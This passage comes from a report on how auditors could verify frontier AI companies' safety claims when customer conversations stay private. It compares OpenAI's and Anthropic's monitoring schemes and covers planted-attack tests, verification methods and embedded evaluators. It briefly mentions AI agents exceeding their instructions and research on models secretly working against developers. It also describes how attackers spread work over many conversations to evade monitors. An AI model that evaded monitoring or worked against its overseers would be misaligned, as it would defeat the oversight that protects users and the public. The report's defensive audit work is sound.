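The second step could limit what the monitor finds. Suppose an attacker spreads the work over 40 innocent-looking conversations, and the sampling policy stores 1% of such conversations. The monitor needs at least two of the 40 to detect a connection, and the chance that the policy stores that many is about 6%. At a 10% sampling rate, the chance would be about 92%. These rates are invented, but they show why an auditor should ask for the real one. OpenAI could also catch more of these attacks by making the first classifier refer anything slightly suspicious, but this would mean storing more innocent conversations.

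Customers can add protection by managing an encryption key themselves, so that OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a record. In OpenAI's workspace products, according to its *EKM Technical FAQ*, OpenAI creates a data key that encrypts the content, and the customer's key service encrypts the data key with a master key that OpenAI never sees. When OpenAI's software needs the content, it calls the customer's service to decrypt the data key.

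If Private Safety Processing works the same way, the customer can cut off access by refusing such requests. But the monitor needs that access to work, so OpenAI's software must at some point handle readable text. The customer is trusting OpenAI to ensure that no other program, and no employee, can use the same permission.

OpenAI also offers a version called Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, in which it stores the content itself. OpenAI's documentation says the company may keep flagged content and a sample of requests. In August OpenAI said customers would control the keys for content on its infrastructure. The documentation's short description of this version says the logs are encrypted but does not mention who holds the keys. It rules out human review "unless required by applicable law". A customer choosing between the two versions may want to ask what OpenAI could read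 if a court ordered it to.

Customers don't always get to choose. With written notice, OpenAI can make particular models ineligible for zero retention for specific customers and keep the content in its own storage. Under a separate arrangement, Safety Retention, which it can impose to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read conversations that its classifiers flag. OpenAI's policy is therefore closer to Anthropic's than its August announcement implied. The main difference is that Anthropic made retention the default for a whole class of models, while OpenAI treats it as an exception for particular customers.

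### How Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards work

Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September, alongside Claude Fable 5.1. Customers can store prompts and answers in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.

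When the software finds something, it creates a Safety Case and sends it to the customer. According to Pogorelec, a Safety Case contains no prompts or answers, and neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review the conversations behind it. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) explains that the customer's security team reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, the head of information security at Wells Fargo, as saying "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

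If a company uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a Google-managed service, however, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data stays in the provider's environment. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so an auditor who is told that a company uses EFS still needs to know which of them it has switched on.

EFS entered public beta on 23 November for eligible customers. Anthropic lets some customers use the Fable models with ordinary zero retention for their own internal business applications until they can move to EFS. Filters still check each request as it arrives, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement. In the meantime, Anthropic goes without the stored evidence from these customers that it had called essential in August. The risk may be smaller for established companies using the model internally, but attackers can still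 steal their credentials.

The retention requirement was still the default in December 2026, although Willing's headline says that Anthropic dropped it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the requirement to six models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which the company added on 9 November. Customers without one of the special arrangements must accept at least 30 days' retention to use these models.

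| | Anthropic's default | EFS with all options on | OpenAI's version with customer storage | OpenAI's version with its own storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the system stores | All prompts and answers | Prompts and answers in a rolling window | Flagged exchanges and a sample | Flagged exchanges and a sample |
| Where | Anthropic's systems or the cloud provider's | The customer's cloud account | The customer's cloud account | OpenAI's systems |
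| Which provider staff can read it | Approved reviewers, for example after a flag | None | None | None, unless the law requires it |
| Who investigates a flag | Anthropic | The customer | The customer | The customer |
| What the provider's staff learn | The flagged conversation | What the customer reports back | Category and severity | Category and severity |

### Whether "zero retention" is the right name

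Both companies describe their systems as compatible with zero data retention. This is accurate if the term means only that the AI company keeps no copy, but it would mislead a customer who takes it to mean that no copy exists.

The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* points out that EFS still requires customers to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Convective similarly notes that OpenAI's system leaves customers holding up to 30 days of encrypted records that their own policies must cover. OpenAI's version with its own storage doesn't fit the name, and OpenAI sensibly calls it "Private Retention".

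The change matters most to a customer that previously kept no logs. Suppose a hospital's doctors use a model under ordinary zero retention and the hospital doesn't save their conversations. If a patient sues, there may be nothing to hand over. Under one of the new schemes, the hospital would hold recent conversations and probably control a key that can open them, so a court could order it to preserve and produce them, much as a court did with OpenAI's ChatGPT logs. The stored conversations could also be stolen.

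The protection that the customer-storage systems add is better described as "no provider staff access", although OpenAI still keeps suspected images of child sexual abuse for manual review.

### False alarms that the provider cannot investigate

Hiding conversations from the provider's staff makes false alarms harder to resolve. Under Anthropic's default policy, a reviewer can open a flagged conversation and see that it was, for example, a student's homework. With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI has only the category and severity when it decides whether to act.

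Suppose the hospital has 40,000 conversations a month and the monitor wrongly flags 1 in 1,000. The hospital would get about 40 false alarms a month, which its security team could probably clear in a day. But one of them might come from the team itself using the model to test the hospital's defences. OpenAI would see the same severe cyberattack alert that a thief using the hospital's account would trigger. It could suspend the account and disrupt the hospital's work, or wait for an explanation and give a real thief more time.

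OpenAI lets customers share relevant material to appeal or to clarify what they were doing. This works for an honest customer that is free to disclose the conversation, but a law firm might have to choose between losing access to the model and revealing a client's secrets. Verifiably-scoped monitoring, described earlier, avoids this choice because a program in an enclave reads the evidence in an appeal.

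Anthropic relies even more on the customer, whose own team decides whether a flag was correct. That team knows the business and has good reason to catch a thief or an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions, but much less reason to report its own employer. A company using Claude to break into a competitor's systems could tell Anthropic that every Safety Case was a false alarm. Anthropic would have no transcript to check, though a long series of serious flags might still make it suspicious. Both providers limit these schemes to eligible customers, which should keep out some dishonest ones, but eligibility checks can't predict what a customer will do later.

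False alarms also help engineers improve a classifier, but these systems give them less information about these errors. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't use the conversations in EFS to train models or classifiers. If customers report only that a flag was wrong, Anthropic's engineers may struggle to find out why.

### How often the monitors succeed

OpenAI's August announcement and Anthropic's September one don't give the share of attacks their monitors catch or the share of innocent conversations they flag. The attack on roughly 50 organisations is evidence that attacks can span many sessions, but it doesn't show how many such attacks a monitor would detect, or how many more it would detect with 30 days of conversations than with one.

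A company would normally estimate how much its monitor misses by having people read a random sample of conversations that the monitor didn't flag. Here the company's staff can't read any conversations. Customers could read a sample instead, but genuine attacks are too rare for this to be practical.

Planting attacks would be a more practical test, and it would not require access to anyone's private conversations. An auditor could write 60 realistic attacks, each spread over several conversations, and have them sent from ordinary business accounts. If the monitor caught all 60, the auditor could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than about 5% of attacks like these. If it caught only 45, a report of 75 genuine attacks would probably mean that about 100 had taken place.

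The auditor would need help to run the test, because both companies approve customers for these schemes and could easily recognise an account in the auditor's own name. A bank that already used the system could plant the attacks instead, with permission from someone at the AI company who kept the test secret from the monitoring team. The results would also apply only to the kinds of attack the auditor had thought of.

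OpenAI's embedded assessors might eventually be able to arrange such a test, because OpenAI includes its monitoring systems in what they evaluate.

### What an outsider still cannot check

A bank can now use a frontier model while keeping its conversations from the model provider's staff. This does little to help an auditor check the provider's claims. The auditor can't read the conversations either, and the safety monitor's alerts go to the customer and the provider, each of which may prefer not to publish them.

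Before the white paper came out, The Next Web observed that nobody outside OpenAI could check whether its system found patterns in conversations without staff reading them. Documentation lets experts look for flaws in the design, but it can't prove that the software OpenAI runs matches it. Gogia similarly told CBINEWS that such systems are feasible but difficult to verify.

The table applies the five questions to what each company has announced, from the position of an auditor with no special access.

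| | Private Safety Processing | EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Are the records complete? | No, the system stores only flagged exchanges and a sample | Possibly for each customer, but an outsider can't confirm it |
| Did they come from the model served? | The alerts don't establish this | The Safety Cases don't establish this |
| Did the computation run as stated? | The auditor has to take OpenAI's word | The auditor has to take the word of Anthropic or the cloud provider |
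| What does the result reveal about individuals? | A category and severity to OpenAI, and more to the customer | A case without prompts or answers, though the customer can read the transcripts |
| Whom must the auditor trust? | OpenAI, and customers to preserve their records | Anthropic or the cloud provider, and customers to preserve their records and judge flags honestly |

Both systems count alerts, but the imaginary company's claim is about conversations in which the model gave serious help with a cyberattack. An alert can concern an attack that failed. If someone sends 500 variations of a request and the model refuses them all, the monitor may raise one serious alert even though no conversation was harmful. It may also raise only one alert when the model helps with an attack in 40 conversations. An auditor therefore couldn't check a limit of 100 harmful conversations by adding up alerts.

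Suppose the imaginary company's 3 million conversations under zero retention moved to one of these systems. A scheme like OpenAI's that randomly sampled 1% of them would leave 30,000 in customers' storage. If every customer let the auditor's software search them and it found nothing harmful, the auditor could conclude only that the rate of harmful conversations was below about 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the company's claimed limit. A scheme like EFS appears to store all the conversations for a time, so the auditor's software could count the harmful ones directly. EFS is therefore the better starting point for an audit, although customers would have to store a larger amount of sensitive data.

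Several things would have to be added to either system before the auditor could rely on the count:

- A commitment to every conversation, with a receipt for the customer, even if the monitor didn't flag or sample it.

- Evidence of what software ran. The monitor could run in a secure enclave, with the customer's key service checking the attestation before it decrypted anything. The auditor would also need an attestation for the model that gave the answers.

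- A joint total. A separate alert for each customer would reveal which customers had a problem. The enclaves could instead combine their counts, add noise for differential privacy and release one signed figure. For a company that also sells its model through cloud providers, the figure would have to include the conversations those providers monitor.

- A measured error rate, for example from planted attacks.

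- A right of access. Customers' contracts would have to let the auditor's program search their records, and the AI company would have to agree not to block an unfavourable result.

In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposes using encryption, secure enclaves and remote attestation to provide guarantees that are stronger and easier to audit than policy alone. The talk also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, security incidents and software updates.

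## How a company could pass a valid check and still mislead the auditor

A company could give the auditor a genuine commitment, a valid attestation and a correct count, and the resulting figure could still be misleading. Those checks cover only the records, model and definitions the company selected, so the auditor also needs ways to detect what the company left out.

### Conversations missing from the log

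Suppose the imaginary company's model gave serious help with cyberattacks in 150 conversations last month, and the company dropped 51 of them before committing to its log. A zero-knowledge proof would correctly show that the log contains 99 harmful conversations, just below the limit of 100.

Receipts held by users might expose this. If a random 5% of users had software that forwarded their receipts to the auditor, there would be a 93% chance that the auditor received a receipt for at least one of the 51 missing conversations. But attackers would switch the forwarding off. If only 1 in 1,000 of them left it on, the chance would fall to 5%. Receipts are therefore better for catching a company that omits a whole product than one that omits its worst conversations.

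Requiring the company to issue a numbered receipt when each conversation opens, before the user types anything, would make it harder to hide harmful conversations. The company couldn't yet know which conversations would turn out to be harmful, and dropping one later would leave a gap in the numbers. It could still keep accounts it already suspected off the numbered system.

Invoices provide a second count of conversations. A hospital that pays for 40,000 conversations can check that the log contains 40,000 commitments under its account, and secure multi-party computation could combine the results of these checks across customers. Free users have no invoices, so the auditor would have to estimate their traffic from the company's computing use. That estimate would be rough, because conversations vary in length and the same chips may also do training or internal work. Even if it were accurate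 to within 2%, the company could still hide 200,000 conversations, far more than the 51 missing ones, which would make up about 0.0005% of the month's output.

The test conversations suggested earlier, which the auditor holds through ordinary accounts, are far better at detecting such tampering. The company in this example drops about a third of its harmful conversations, which are a minute share of its traffic. If the auditor got serious help with harmful requests in eight conversations, and the company treated them like any others, at least one would be missing from the log with 96% probability. The same eight would be about as likely to expose a company that replaced harmful answers with refusals, because the auditor would have the original answers. An auditor relying on proofs of randomly chosen conversations would need a sample of about 600,000 for similar confidence.

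Getting those eight conversations is the hard part, because the auditor needs people who can get past the model's safeguards using accounts the company can't distinguish from real attackers'.

A company can also mislead an auditor by choosing which genuine records to show. Suppose a lender has 2,000 applicants and publishes the records of 1,000 of them:

| | Men approved | Men refused | Women approved | Women refused |
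|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 600 | 400 | 400 | 600 |
| Published records | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

Suppose a lender's approval rates for men and women differ by 20 percentage points, but it publishes a sample of its records that shows no gap. The sample also looks representative, because half the applicants are women and half were approved, as in the full records. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2020), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, showed that a company can choose such a sample so that the bias is hard to detect by statistical comparison with the full population. The auditor can prevent this by drawing the sample at random after the company has committed to the full list of records.

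### A different model for the auditor

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. An AI company could similarly send an auditor's requests to a more cautious model than the one its customers use. *Beyond Training* lists lying about which model is in use as one of the threats a dishonest operator poses.

Researchers who study fairness audits call this kind of manipulation fairwashing. A lender might answer a regulator's test cases with a fair model and decide real applications with a biased one. Proofs such as AudiFair's tie a test result to a committed model, but they don't show which model the lender later uses. *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits* (Bourrée et al., 2023) studies auditors who compare answers from an official interface with answers collected from the public service. This comparison can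 expose manipulation only if the auditor knows how much the two sets of answers would differ without it.

For a chatbot, the auditor could send the same attack requests through its official account and through ordinary ones. If the model helped with 1% of requests from the official account and 5% from the others, an auditor accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm would need about 280 requests of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

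An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can look for any change in the answers the company's service gives, harmful or not. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy and from a commercial service. Their test measures whether answers from the same source resemble one another more than they resemble answers from the other source. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the alterations they tried. They also tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. These differences don't prove dishonesty, since a provider may compress a model to save money without thinking it has changed the product.

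Such tests become much weaker if the company substitutes another model only occasionally. If it substitutes 10% of requests, the difference between the two sets of answers is a tenth of what it would be with full substitution, and the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) also found that text-only tests have trouble detecting subtle or adaptive substitution.

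### Checking answers despite rounding differences

Checking individual answers avoids this problem. An auditor could run the model again and check that the result is identical, but results can differ even when the company is honest, because computers round numbers and different chips may add them in a different order. For example, if you round every step to three significant figures, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, but adding the two 4s first and then 1,000 gives 1,010. In a language model, a much smaller difference can change one token, and every later token may then change.

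*DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) addresses this by having the checker give the recorded answer to a trusted copy of the model and test, token by token, whether the copy would have made nearly the same choice with the same random numbers. In one experiment, the provider had secretly compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each. Given 300 tokens from the uncompressed model and 300 from the compressed one, the method could tell them apart more than 99.9% of the time. A second version, in which the provider also records compact fingerprints of the model's activations, needed only two tokens.

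*TOPLOC*, by Ong and colleagues (2025), also uses fingerprints of activations, which take up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 4 KB for a 500-token answer. In the researchers' tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even when different types of GPU produced and checked the answers.

The trusted copy needs both the secret weights and the user's prompt, so an outside auditor would probably have to run it in a secure enclave. Jin and colleagues' system makes this easier for large models, because the enclave recalculates one block at a time and never has to hold the whole model. The system can also check fine-tuning, the extra training a provider does on a customer's data. Jin and colleagues point out that two earlier methods are narrower, since SVIP detects only the use of a cheaper model to generate answers and vTune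 detects only whether a provider skipped the fine-tuning entirely.

Fixing the random numbers in advance also prevents a company from repeating a harmful request until the model refuses. The auditor and the company could jointly generate a secret number and derive each conversation's random numbers from it. Repeating the request would then give almost the same answer every time.

The match would be only approximate because the check has to tolerate rounding differences. When two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can determine which one the model picks, so the auditor has to accept either. If that happened at five points in an answer, the company could generate about 32 acceptable versions and choose the most cautious.

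The auditor also needs a commitment to the hidden instructions that the company gives the model and to any filters around it. The same weights may refuse a request under one set of instructions and answer it under another.

### A correct count of the wrong thing

A company can lower its reported rate of harmful conversations without improving its model by changing what it counts as a conversation. Suppose it counts 150 harmful conversations out of 10 million, a rate of 1.5 in 100,000, which is above its claimed limit. If it then starts counting the automatic request that generates a title for each chat as a separate conversation, the total doubles to 20 million and the rate falls to 0.75 in 100,000. A zero-knowledge proof of the new rate would be valid, although the model helped just as many attackers.

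The parties can prevent this by fixing the definition of a conversation before anyone counts. Brundage and colleagues go further and recommend that auditors be able to choose the measures instead of just validating the company's. They also want each finding to list its assumptions and to expire automatically when an important assumption stops being true. A change in how the company counts conversations would be a good reason for expiry.

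Even a well-defined count covers only the behaviour that someone thought to measure. A classifier for cyberattacks won't detect that the model has started telling people to stop taking their medication. Summaries such as Clio's can reveal unexpected behaviour if it is common enough to form a cluster. The auditor could also ask users for permission to read their conversations. If 3,000 randomly selected users each agreed to share one conversation, a reader would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of any given behaviour that occurs in 1 in 1,000 conversations. Reading them all would take about 100 hours at two minutes each. However, users who refuse may use the model differently from those who agree, and they would certainly include any attackers.

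The classifier's errors are another problem. If it catches a share *s* of harmful conversations and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, the true rate of harm is

(share flagged − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

This correction works well for common behaviour but badly for rare harm, because *f* is hard to measure precisely enough. Suppose *f* is 1 in 1,000, and the auditor estimates it by having people read a million harmless conversations. About 1,000 of these would be false alarms, with a typical sampling error of 32. Over the company's 10 million conversations, that error grows to about 320, more than three times the limit the auditor is trying to check.

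Reading a sample of the conversations that the classifier flagged is far better. Suppose it flags 10,100, of which 100 are really harmful. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 10 harmful ones, and an estimate of the total based on it would typically be off by about 30. This takes a thousandth of the reading and gives a tenth of the error. Readers would still see private conversations, though customers could do the reading themselves if the auditor trusted them to report honestly.

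Planted attacks, like those suggested earlier for testing safety monitors, give only a rough estimate of how much the classifier misses. If it caught 140 of 200 planted attacks, its detection rate for attacks like these would probably be between 64% and 76%. If readers then confirmed 70 real cases among all the flagged conversations, the true total would be between about 92 and 110, so the auditor couldn't say whether the company had stayed below 100. To support such a precise claim, a company needs a better classifier or a figure well below its limit.

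### Evaluators working inside the companies

An evaluator working inside the company can notice problems that the company's records don't show. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, including whether the company's monitors cover all the places where the model runs. For example, an engineer could tell the evaluator about an unmonitored product that would never appear in a committed log.

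METR's first assessment at Anthropic ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, so it did not test claims about customers' conversations.

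METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the publication terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The terms were broader than the few predefined categories Anthropic described in its October announcement. According to METR, Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential details that might help competitors progress faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on that material.

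METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The terms of this review were better than some earlier arrangements. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post.

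In November OpenAI agreed to host four organisations. The table draws on OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted by Mowshowitz, and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Organisation | What it examines | What it works with |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, test results and flagged behaviour |
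| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | Saved versions of the model, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests measure deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts from training and tests |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | The model's internal workings |

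The table does not include customers' conversations. Evaluators could come across users' words in training data, which may include chats from consumers who let OpenAI train on them, but that does not give evaluators permission to examine last month's traffic. Anthropic's clearest precedent is the 2026 pilot with outside researchers. Captain Compliance reports that METR took part, but neither METR nor the other groups saw the conversations themselves. Neither company has announced a general right for embedded evaluators to read customers' conversations.

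Transluce's terms with OpenAI show how limited an embedded assessment can be. Its staff get six weeks at OpenAI from early December 2026, and Transluce says their access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. In return, Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

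NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least quarterly. A six-week visit could reveal a badly designed monitor, but it couldn't show that the company was still using the improved version in the spring.

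Technical checks can help fill that gap because they can run every day after the evaluators leave. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

These methods can also help evaluators publish what they find. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee mentions that one product bypasses the safety log. If customers' invoices for that product show 40,000 conversations and the log has no commitments for them, Apollo has evidence that doesn't depend on the employee. If a company redacts a sensitive figure, a zero-knowledge proof could show that the figure is below an agreed limit without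 revealing it. The proof can't establish that the figure measures what the company says it does, so the evaluator could check that first.

### The AI Assurance Levels

An audit's readers need to know how much the auditor had to take on trust. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best practice at the time of the proposal. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
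- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 requires the auditor to take fewer assumptions for granted and examine more of the company's systems and procedures. Brundage and colleagues judged that it was not yet feasible, for both technical and organisational reasons.
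- AAL-4 would allow the auditor to rule out deception serious enough to change the conclusions. It was not yet feasible either.

The levels describe confidence in the audit, not the safety of the model. A company could fail an AAL-4 audit while a safer competitor had undergone only an AAL-1 audit.

At the imaginary company, an AAL-1 auditor might test the model and read the company's account of how it counts harmful conversations. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview the engineers, examine the classifier and trace how conversations reach the log. METR's work at Anthropic seems close to AAL-2 in depth of access, but it covered one subject rather than the whole company. To reach AAL-4, an auditor would have to rule out a hidden server or a second, unlogged version of the model.

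Current technical methods don't provide that assurance on their own. *Beyond Training* found most oversight methods commercially ready, but this holds only if the company running the model cooperates. The paper rated none of the methods adequate against an operator with a state's resources. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that leading companies run early pilots of AAL-3 audits, and later of AAL-4 audits, with auditors, researchers and governments.
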